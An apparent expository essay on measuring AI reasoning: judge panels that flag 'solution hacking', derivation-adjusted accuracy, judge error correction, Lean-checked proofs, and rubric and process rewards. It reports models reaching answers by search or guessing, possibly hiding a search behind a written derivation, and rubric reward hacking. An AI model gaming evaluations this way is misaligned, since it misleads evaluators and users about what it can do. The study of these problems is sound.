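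The final judge is a panel of the same three models, which decides by majority vote. The panel receives the problem and the solution but not the stored answer. No model judges its own solutions, so when one of the three wrote the solution, the other two must agree before the panel flags it.

The panel's verdicts then go into a score called derivation-adjusted accuracy, or DAA:

$$\text{DAA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\,(1-H_i)$$

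Here $C_i$ is 1 if the answer to problem $i$ is right, and $H_i$ is 1 if the panel flags the solution as hacked. If a model answers 50 of 100 problems correctly and the panel flags 10 of those solutions as hacked, its accuracy is 50% and its DAA is 40%.

Ren and colleagues applied this to 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The problems came from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. These are the results for five of the models:

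| Model | Accuracy | Right answers that were hacked | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest share of hacked right answers among the eleven models, and GPT-4.1 has the highest. GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy but the third-highest DAA.

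Hacking was much more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to HLE questions. These rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, although the formal definition covers only those that led to right ones. The averages for the harder problems also include weak models such as GPT-4.1. With only the strongest version from each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, still a steep rise.

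Newer versions usually hacked less. The rate fell from 49.5% with GPT-5.1 to 37.0% with GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% with Opus 4.7. But it rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8.

### Six consecutive primes

One of the study's main examples gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162.3, and reasoned that the primes must be close to it. It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplied sequences of primes until one gave the right product.

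The same method works by hand on a smaller number. Suppose the product of three consecutive primes is 1,001. Its cube root is just over 10, and the nearest primes are 5, 7, 11 and 13. Since 5 × 7 × 11 is 385 and 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001, the answer is 7, 11 and 13.

Ren and colleagues count the six-prime solution as a hack by all three tests. They say the search replaces the intended derivation and checks only that the candidate matches the product. But every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so if six consecutive primes multiply to the given number, no other answer is possible. The solution therefore seems to pass the third test, and whether it is a hack depends on what the problem's author wanted to examine.

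A user who only wanted the primes has no reason to object to the search, because the answer is right and they can confirm it with a few lines of code. The search is a fault for someone who uses the problem to measure skill in number theory, because the score would credit the model with a skill it didn't use. A pupil might still learn something from the search, since estimating the size of an answer before looking for it is a good habit.

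The thallium solution is worse for nearly everyone, because even a user who only wants the name of the salt can't tell from the solution whether the name is right. The definition of solution hacking covers both cases, but a missing justification matters to any reader who needs to trust the answer, whereas an unintended method matters mainly to examiners and teachers.

### What happens when shortcuts are forbidden

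Ren and colleagues also tested instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let the model say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. They compared four versions with an ordinary prompt on 1,008 solutions by the three panel models. The strictest version told the model to name its method in advance, never to search or guess, and to mark each key step as derived or guessed. A milder one told the model that a correct value alone would get no credit, but allowed an exhaustive search where that was the intended method.

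| Instruction | Accuracy | DAA | Solutions flagged as hacks | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Mild | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell by 8.2 points but DAA fell by only 3.4, so the researchers conclude that much of the lost score had never reflected real ability. That is broadly right, but about 40% of the lost points came from solutions the panel would have accepted. The mild instruction looks better because it removed almost half the hacks without reducing DAA.

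On competition maths, where the models could solve more of the problems, one of the other instructions raised DAA from 51.9% to 56.2%. At least some models that had taken a shortcut there could find a proper derivation when they had to.

The panel sees only the written solution, so a model could still find the answer by searching in its hidden reasoning and then write a derivation for it. This would be fine for a pupil if the derivation was sound, but someone measuring how the model solves problems would miss the search they wanted to detect.

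### How judge errors change a score

All these figures depend on the panel, which agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, compared with 65% for a judge that called every solution clean. The panel wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%) and missed 40 of 103 hacked ones (39%). It caught 76% of the hacks in maths but only 44% in chemistry.

Judges tend to miss a hack when they can't or don't redo the work. In one maths solution, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a certain number was prime. An early version of the judge accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was $23^2 \times 1867$.

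To see what such errors do to a score, let $h$ be the true share of hacked solutions. The panel catches 61% of the hacks and wrongly flags 17% of the rest, so it reports

$$r = 0.61\,h + 0.17\,(1-h)$$

It would report a hack rate of 17% if no solutions were hacked, 39% if half were, and 61% if all were. The errors narrow the range of reported rates, so differences between models look smaller than they are. When the true rate is about 30%, false alarms and misses cancel out and the reported rate is correct.

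*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring a judge's two error rates on examples with human labels and using them to correct the score. Solving the equation above for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{r - 0.17}{0.61 - 0.17}$$

For the whole set of solutions, this changes the reported 33.2% to about 37%. But Kimi K3's reported rate of 12.3% becomes negative, which is impossible, so the error rates from the 300 labelled solutions evidently don't apply to every model and problem. One reason is that the sample had unusually many suspicious solutions, so the panel had more chances for false alarms and fewer for misses than usual.

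Ren and colleagues describe all their hack rates as lower bounds. A different correction, which accounts for how they chose the sample, supports this on average. For the three strongest models, it raised the early judge's estimates from 31% to about 37% in maths, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. However, the rate for an individual model may not be too low.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. For the three models on the panel, both remaining judges must flag a solution for it to count, while two votes out of three are enough for the other models. This rule makes the panel members look somewhat better, although Gemini's rate was also low (13.4%) when a single outside judge assessed it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest remaining bias can reverse the order of two nearly tied models. Kimi K3's 1.3-point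 lead over Gemini in DAA is therefore too small to mean much.

### Grading steps and whole proofs

Some benchmarks, such as ProcessBench, test the graders. The small checker that Fan and colleagues trained on outcomes scored 85.2 on ProcessBench. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that this score is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A checker that finds the first error in 60% of the flawed solutions and approves 90% of the correct ones scores 72, and a checker that approves everything scores 0. By this measure, automatic checkers are now fairly good at finding mistakes.

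They do worse on PRMBench, which also includes redundant steps and missing conditions. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four small models, which located the first error in 58% to 67% of cases. In 11 of 12 comparisons, telling the models the correct final answer made no significant difference to how well they located the error.

Checking steps is also a poor way to detect solution hacking. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on solutions with right answers, it found an error in 85% of the hacked ones but also in 53% of the clean ones. Such a checker can miss a numerical search that contains no false steps, and it can flag a genuine derivation for a slip that doesn't affect the answer. DAA doesn't measure soundness, because it removes solutions that used a shortcut but keeps those that contain ordinary mistakes.

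Grading a whole proof requires judging how serious each mistake is, and even experts differ on this. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to USAMO 2025 problems. Two human graders gave the same mark out of 7 to 58% of the 48 solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks as closely as the two graders agreed with each other.

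A proof's score can depend heavily on which model grades it. *Beyond Benchmarks* had three models grade the same USAMO 2026 proofs before people reviewed the marks. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs scored 47.0% after human review. GPT-5.4 also gave them 47.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 itself gave them 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. Gemini also gave its own proofs a higher score (85.7%) than they received after review (74.4%).

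Different versions of the same judge can also give different scores. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 scored the same proofs an average of 0.34 points higher, out of 7, than Gemini 3.1 did. A model's apparent improvement since last year may therefore come from a more lenient judge, unless the same judge scored both sets of proofs.

Using several judges, or one judge several times, reduces random errors. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models did as well as frontier judges at pass/fail grading, for 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote to pass a proof let fewer bad proofs through than a majority vote did, but rejected more good ones.

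More votes don't correct a mistake that all the judges make, and the judges' agreement can make a wrong score look reliable. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that entered IMO 2026. Its own verifiers and a separate jury of models both estimated its score at about 32 points out of 42, but the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point each.

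### The case for checking only answers

Comparing two numbers still has advantages. It takes almost no work, gives the same result every time, and lets anyone who doubts a mark check the two answers. Having people grade the path takes much more work. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs. Graders may also have no clear way to settle whether a search was a legitimate method, as with the six primes.

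A right answer can be good evidence of sound work if it is hard to reach any other way. Ren and colleagues found hack rates of 42% on the maths questions in HLE but only 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark whose answers are formulas. They suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas, although the comparison doesn't prove this. If they are right, benchmark designers could discourage many shortcuts by asking for a different kind of answer, without needing a judge to evaluate the path.

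However, answer checks are less objective than they look, because somebody has to write the stored answers and the rule for comparing them. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine six physics benchmarks. In one PHYBench problem, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. The automatic grader gave this answer zero, although it equals the stored answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

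On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to faults in the question, the stored answer or the grader, and only four to the model. After they corrected or removed faulty material, the model's score on the physics part of HLE rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

This result and the finding that answer-only scores are too high can both be true, because a bad answer key lowers a score by rejecting correct work, while a shortcut raises it by earning credit for work the model didn't do. The two studies also examined different kinds of cases. For four of the six benchmarks, including HLE, the physicists audited only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so they could not find undeserved successes there.

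Even so, errors in an answer key are easier to fix than errors by a path judge. Once someone corrects the key, the correction applies to every future response from any model. A path judge has to judge each solution separately, and may get the next one wrong.

A formal proof can be checked in full without relying on anyone's judgement. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) requires proofs in Lean and counts a problem as solved only if two independent programs accept the proof. It doesn't report answer accuracy, because guessing on its yes-or-no questions would score 50%. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also require formal proofs for 68 problems that were open in August 2026, so nobody could have supplied an answer key.

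The same approach can make an outcome check for software more complete. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 produced code that passed the tests for 421 of 500 tasks in one setting. However, 122 of those solutions failed a further check because they violated the formal specification, which lowered the success rate from 84.2% to 59.8%.

Formal proofs are still difficult to write. In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 gave the right final answer to 74% of questions taken from recent research papers, but produced valid Lean proofs for only 17% of a separate set of research results. Some of those proofs would have needed thousands of lines of code, so failures on them may reflect the difficulty of formalising an argument more than an inability to find one.

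## Proofs that are correct but not understood

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing formal proofs faster than anyone could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. It puts the share with a complete proof in Lean at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third.

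On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced and was widely seen as the most important open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about 520 days.

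If someone proved the Riemann hypothesis with a correct proof that nobody understood, mathematicians would know that the hypothesis is true but couldn't yet explain why. Whether such a proof is finished depends on whether people want only to know that the hypothesis is true or also to understand why.

### Three standards for a proof

A proof can end in the right place, it can consist entirely of valid steps, and it can bring a given reader to understand why the conclusion holds. These are separate standards, as a small example from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, helps to show. The theorem is that

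$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. A faulty proof factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and states that neither factor is negative. The theorem is true, so this proof ends in the right place, but the factorisation is wrong. At $x = 0$, $p(x)$ is 1 and the supposed factorisation gives −1.

The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. A square is never negative, and neither is $x+1$ when $x \ge -1$, so their product can't be negative. Someone who follows this can also explain why the theorem fails below −1, where $x+1$ is negative.

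Valid steps don't guarantee that kind of understanding. A whole Lean proof can be a single general-purpose command, as in the logic experiment by Chen and colleagues. The command searches for a derivation, and if it finds one, every step is valid, but the reader may see only the command's name.

### What Lean checks

The author of a Lean proof writes the definitions, the theorem and the argument in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. If $s_t$ is 1 when step $t$ passes and 0 when it doesn't, the verdict on a proof $\tau$ is

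$$s(\tau) = \prod_t s_t$$

and a single invalid step anywhere makes it 0. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running an independently written kernel on the proof. It went through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend, and found no errors.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. A person still has to do that, as Idrissi (2026) points out in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't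 accept a false proof.

As a process reward, this is far more reliable than a PRM's score, but it can't distinguish a proof that people can follow from one they can't. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a new version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Both versions pass, so both would earn a reward of 1, and training with GRPO would not favour either.

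Lean also checks only the Lean text, which may differ from the text people read. Bastounis and colleagues show an exchange in which a user gave ChatGPT the faulty proof about $p(x)$ and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, which Lean accepted, but the user's written proof was still wrong.

The same paper describes a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper bounds $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs $m+5$, so it proves something weaker. The main theorem is still proved, and Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the written estimate is false. But a student who works through the paper relies on steps that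 Lean hasn't checked.

### Understanding as the product

The classic case for understanding is the geometer William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston argues that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, regardless of how many theorems they prove. One of his examples is the computer proof that four colours are enough for any map (the four-colour theorem). He thought the controversy over this proof came from people's desire to understand the theorem and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

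Thurston was also defending his own work. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that his essay replied to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised his work as an example of speculative mathematics, and that people who cite the essay often forget this.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) revives Thurston's view with an example from Bessis's own research. Bessis's second-best theorem took only a few pages to prove once the right definitions were in place. Finding those definitions was the hard part, and they later appeared in a 700-page book. A reward for proved theorems would miss most of this work, because the definitions aren't the answer to any stated problem.

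In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which consists of ideas that people can grasp, share and use. Until AI separated them, the two went together because nobody could write a very complicated valid proof without first grasping its main ideas. They think OpenAI has answered the Navier–Stokes problem but hasn't solved it. They therefore reject the idea that mathematics, like Go, is a game that machines have now won.

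De Toffoli and Duede add in a later article, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Lean preserves part of this because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check, so Rubinstein didn't have to trust Alpöge or Anthropic. But the check gives only a reason to believe the theorem, while a proof people can understand also explains why the theorem is true.

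Refusing to call the result a solution is partly a choice of words. Idrissi would agree that the work isn't done until someone understands the answer, but has no trouble saying the result is known to be true.

An intelligible argument can also fail to prove anything, and De Toffoli and Duede consider this at least as serious a problem. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts that one expert had already spent months on the draft, but other readers, with help from AI models, reported problems to Vakil in about eight hours.

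### Knowing first and understanding later

Idrissi argues that a known truth can have enormous value even if its proof explains nothing. For example, a standard test for whether a large number $n$ is prime tries random smaller numbers that might show that $n$ is not prime, which leaves a tiny chance of error. Number theorists had already shown that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, trying every number up to $2(\ln n)^2$ removes that chance. For a number with 100 digits, that means at most about 106,000 trials. Alpöge's proof covers the version of the hypothesis that this test requires, and someone who runs the test needs to know only that the hypothesis is true.

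The practical gain here is small because the random tests are already fast. Leech and colleagues make the same point about a weaker result in OpenAI's October release. Mathematicians gain more, because many of their theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis and they can now drop that assumption.

A formal check can also confirm a proof that people wrote but couldn't fully verify. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument grew to more than 500 pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, its formal verification was complete only in November 2026. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, but they were minor and correctable. That fits Thurston's observation that people are bad at checking formal correctness but good at sensing when an idea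 is weak. Quanta also notes that no one had fully understood the classification, so mathematicians were relying on proofs that no single person understood long before AI wrote any.

People have begun trying to understand the Riemann proof. Two days after its release, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to it in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. The guide still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it states but doesn't prove in ordinary terms. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the proof's ideas. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises clearer papers and money for workshops on understanding major AI results.

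However, people may have less incentive to do this work once the answer is known. In a post on 3 September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Engineers and forecasters can already simulate fluids well, so the problem mattered mainly for the new mathematics people might develop while trying to solve it.

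Thurston saw something similar happen without AI. As a young researcher, Thurston quickly proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, in papers that few people could follow. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the field, and graduate students stopped entering it, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston blamed the difficulty of the papers and the lack of credit left for others. In a smaller case, Bessis announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof, which Bessis says "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

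These are recollections of single cases, and people haven't stopped working on fluid equations yet. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao lists two further results on these equations from November, one with a proof that people can read. But both relied heavily on AI, so they are weak evidence about whether students will still choose the subject.

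### Proofs compared with programs

*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) treats the obscurity of AI proofs as a technical problem. A Lean proof is a kind of program, and programmers have long had to make sense of other people's code. Letovsky's doctoral work in the 1980s included software that replaced familiar patterns in a program with names, to make the program shorter and easier to understand.

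The suggested measure for proofs is their length relative to a shared library. Concepts already in the library don't add to this length, and the author can define a repeated pattern once and then refer to it. A 40-line argument that occurs 50 times takes up 2,000 lines, but writing it once and referring to it by name in 50 places takes 90 lines. An AI system that never introduces such names makes its proofs longer and harder to follow than necessary.

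A program can calculate a proof's length, which is a great advantage, and the shortened Riemann proof shows how much a proof can sometimes be compressed. But length alone doesn't determine how readable a proof is. Sernau and colleagues published a compact edition of 76,000 lines and a "readable" one of about 300,000. Letovsky acknowledges that there may be other criteria.

Thurston's essay lists several ways to think about the derivative, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object and the best straight-line approximation near a point. A formal library needs only one definition, and an algorithm that removes duplicates might discard the rest. But learning these different ways of thinking is a large part of how a person comes to understand the derivative.

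### Whose understanding to measure

A proof's length relative to a library also depends on whose library it is. When Thurston explained a proof about three-dimensional spaces, some parts took two minutes for topologists and an hour for analysts, and other parts were the reverse. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising to the needs of others.

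A reward for understanding would therefore have to name its readers. One could give reader $r$ a set of questions before and after reading the proof, and let $U_r(\tau)$ be the rise in the share of right answers. With weights $w_r$ for different readers, and Lean's verdict $s(\tau)$ to exclude invalid proofs, the reward would be

$$R(\tau) = s(\tau)\sum_r w_r\,U_r(\tau)$$

Suppose one valid proof raises topologists' scores by 60 points and analysts' by 5, while another raises both by 30. The first gets the higher reward if topologists have more than about 45% of the weight, and otherwise the second does. Checking the proofs in Lean doesn't settle that choice, and Idrissi doubts that any single ranking of proofs from good to bad could capture everything they accomplish.

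Asking readers whether a proof was clear would be easy, but it could reward proofs that are pleasant to read and hard to learn from. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao argues that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. An overly polished proof can make the hard steps look as routine as the easy ones. It would be better to ask readers to find a planted error, explain what happens without one of the assumptions, or use the method on a related problem.

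Tao instead proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. This standard is demanding, but a specialist could meet it with a proof that nobody in the neighbouring field understands.

Measuring understanding is also slow. Unlike a kernel, which can check the same proof repeatedly, a person can read it for the first time only once. To compare 64 versions of a proof, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, a developer would need at least 64 readers with similar backgrounds, and many more to average out the differences between them. Even then, the test would cover only what people learn in an afternoon. Tao's list of goals for solving a problem ends with other mathematicians absorbing the result into their work and finally into textbooks, which can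 take decades.

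## Designing rewards for text that people will read

Since testing readers is too slow for training, developers use quicker scores, and each of these favours some kinds of writing over others.

The simplest reward is a single score for the whole response, given by an RLHF reward model trained on people's choices between responses. Nobody has to define a good response in advance. For example, people who compare two jokes don't have to explain why one is funnier. The score can depend on anything in the text, including its tone and the order of its ideas.

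A preference model learns whatever predicts the raters' choices, even if the raters wouldn't defend it when asked. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that these models tend to pick up on length, formatting and the raters' biases, and that they need many comparisons. It is also hard to tell from a single number what went wrong. A medical answer may score badly because the dose is wrong or because the tone is cold.

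### Rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues instead gave a judge model a separate rubric for each prompt. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (excess acid in the blood) in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the initial dose in the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast could harm him.

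The table below applies the rubric to two invented responses. Response A calculates 780 mEq, calls the acidosis severe and recommends the full amount without a warning. Response B recommends 150 mEq and warns that a larger initial dose could be dangerous, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
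| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation and then the reduced dose | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids recommending the full amount without a warning | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

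The weights are the ones Gunjal and colleagues chose by hand for each category. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Response A earns 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, a reward of 0.32, and B earns 2.6 points, or 0.49. This order is right, but it depends on the judge being strict. Response A partly meets two of the criteria it fails, because it shows the calculation without the reduced dose and mentions the severity without advising caution. A lenient judge that accepted both would raise A's reward to 0.51, above B's. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of the points judges wrongly awarded in its experiments were for two-part criteria where the response met only one part.

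Fixed points can also give the same score to responses whose errors differ in seriousness. Suppose one response recommends an unsafe 400 mEq as the reduced dose but meets every other criterion. Another recommends the right dose but leaves out the blood values and the remark about severity. The first loses 1.0 point and the second loses 0.7 + 0.3, so both get 0.81.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, address such ties with a statistical method from exam scoring. They treat the criteria as exam questions that all measure one underlying quality, and estimate that quality from the pattern of verdicts. With a four-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on four sets of rubrics by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. The method assumes that a better response is more likely to meet each criterion, which is doubtful if, for example, the responses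 that quote the most blood values aren't the ones with the safest doses.

A simpler change is to let failure on certain criteria cancel the rest of the reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026) removes credit for the answer and all other criteria when a response falls into a listed pitfall. Response A would then get 0, however lenient the judge was about the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check any criterion with a definite target, such as an option letter or a time, and a judge model to check the others. A program could also check for a dose of 150 mEq, but not whether the explanation made sense.

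Gunjal and colleagues also tried leaving the weighting to the judge, which read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
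| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone accounts for much of the improvement. HealthBench scores responses by rubric, which also favours models trained with rubrics. But in a separate experiment, training with science rubrics raised scores on a multiple-choice test by up to 7% in relative terms, so the benefit isn't limited to rubric-scored tests.

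Pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at anticipating the mistakes a response might contain. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easy, but an answer can mislead or go off topic in too many ways to list. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something.

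They then trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge. Other frontier models compared its responses with the untrained model's, and preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric but the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness, so a patient who wanted a short, accurate answer would have been better off with the untrained model. The experiment doesn't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused these changes, because nobody trained a model on balanced rubrics for comparison.

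### Scores for parts of a text

A rubric can show that an answer is incomplete, but not which sentence is false. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, trained a PRM to find bad sentences in notes that a language model writes from doctor-patient conversations.

The researchers first had to decide what counts as a step in a medical note. They counted the name of each medical problem as one step and each sentence about it as another. An extra step after the last sentence on each problem marks whether the note covered that problem completely, and a final step does the same for the whole note. For training data, they added mistakes to good notes, either by inserting false, invented or vague sentences written by Gemini or by deleting sentences. Nobody had to label the steps by hand, because the researchers knew where the mistakes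 were.

In one example, a patient had neck pain after a car accident. The PRM gave 0.007 to a sentence that prescribed a heat wrap and neck brace nobody had mentioned. It scored the completeness of that part of the note at 0.11 because the note left out an MRI the doctor had ordered.

In a test with 80 cases, the PRM distinguished the good note from versions with planted mistakes 98.8% of the time. It correctly predicted which of three notes physicians would prefer only 56.2% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The 56.2% is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same cases to pick the best version of the PRM. Planted mistakes evidently cover only part of what physicians look for in a note.

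### Sums, products, minimums and means

Comparing whole texts requires combining each text's step scores into a single number, and the rule for combining them affects how long a text a model learns to write. The first two columns below are for solutions in which every step scores 0.9. The third is for a solution with three steps that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.5. The last is for the same solution with four filler steps added, such as restatements of the question, each scoring 0.99.

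| Rule | Four steps | Ten steps | One weak step | Weak step and filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores encourages the model to write more steps, because any step with a positive score adds to the total. Splitting one sentence into two can nearly double its credit. Multiplying the scores encourages fewer steps, because every score below 1 lowers the product. If each step scores 0.9, the model can raise its reward from 0.35 to 0.66 by condensing ten steps into four, even if a pupil needed all ten.

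The minimum doesn't favour any length when all the steps are equally good, but each added step is another chance of a low score. Suppose a step scores 0.9 most of the time and 0.5 one time in five. A four-step solution avoids the lower score 41% of the time and a ten-step solution only 11%, so the minimum mildly favours short solutions. The mean doesn't favour any length either when the steps are equally good, but filler can offset a weak step's low score, as the last column shows.

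Multiplying scores together favours short texts, and the completeness steps of Wang, Gao and colleagues counteract this. Suppose a note has five sentences that each score 0.9. Leaving out the one about the MRI raises the product from 0.59 to 0.66. With a completeness step that scores 0.9 for the full note and 0.11 for the shorter one, the same omission lowers the product from 0.53 to 0.07.

The researchers compared several rules on the 80 cases. The product identified the physicians' favourite in 45 of them, the mean in 44, the minimum in 36 and the sum in 30, which is barely better than guessing. The sum was clearly a poor choice for these notes, but the product and the mean differed by only one case.

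With products and minimums, a single mistake by the PRM can also decide the result. If ten sound steps each deserve 0.9 and the PRM wrongly gives one of them 0.1, the product falls from 0.35 to 0.04 and the minimum from 0.9 to 0.1, while the mean falls only from 0.9 to 0.82. According to *VeriGate*, products of PRM scores matched answer correctness reasonably well on MATH problems, but many correct solutions to harder problems got low scores.

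### Combining answer and step scores

When a program can check the answer, developers also have to decide what happens if the answer check and the step scores disagree. The simplest method is to add them. Let $a$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $s$ a score between 0 and 1 for the steps, and $\alpha$ the weight of the answer:

$$R = \alpha a + (1-\alpha)s$$

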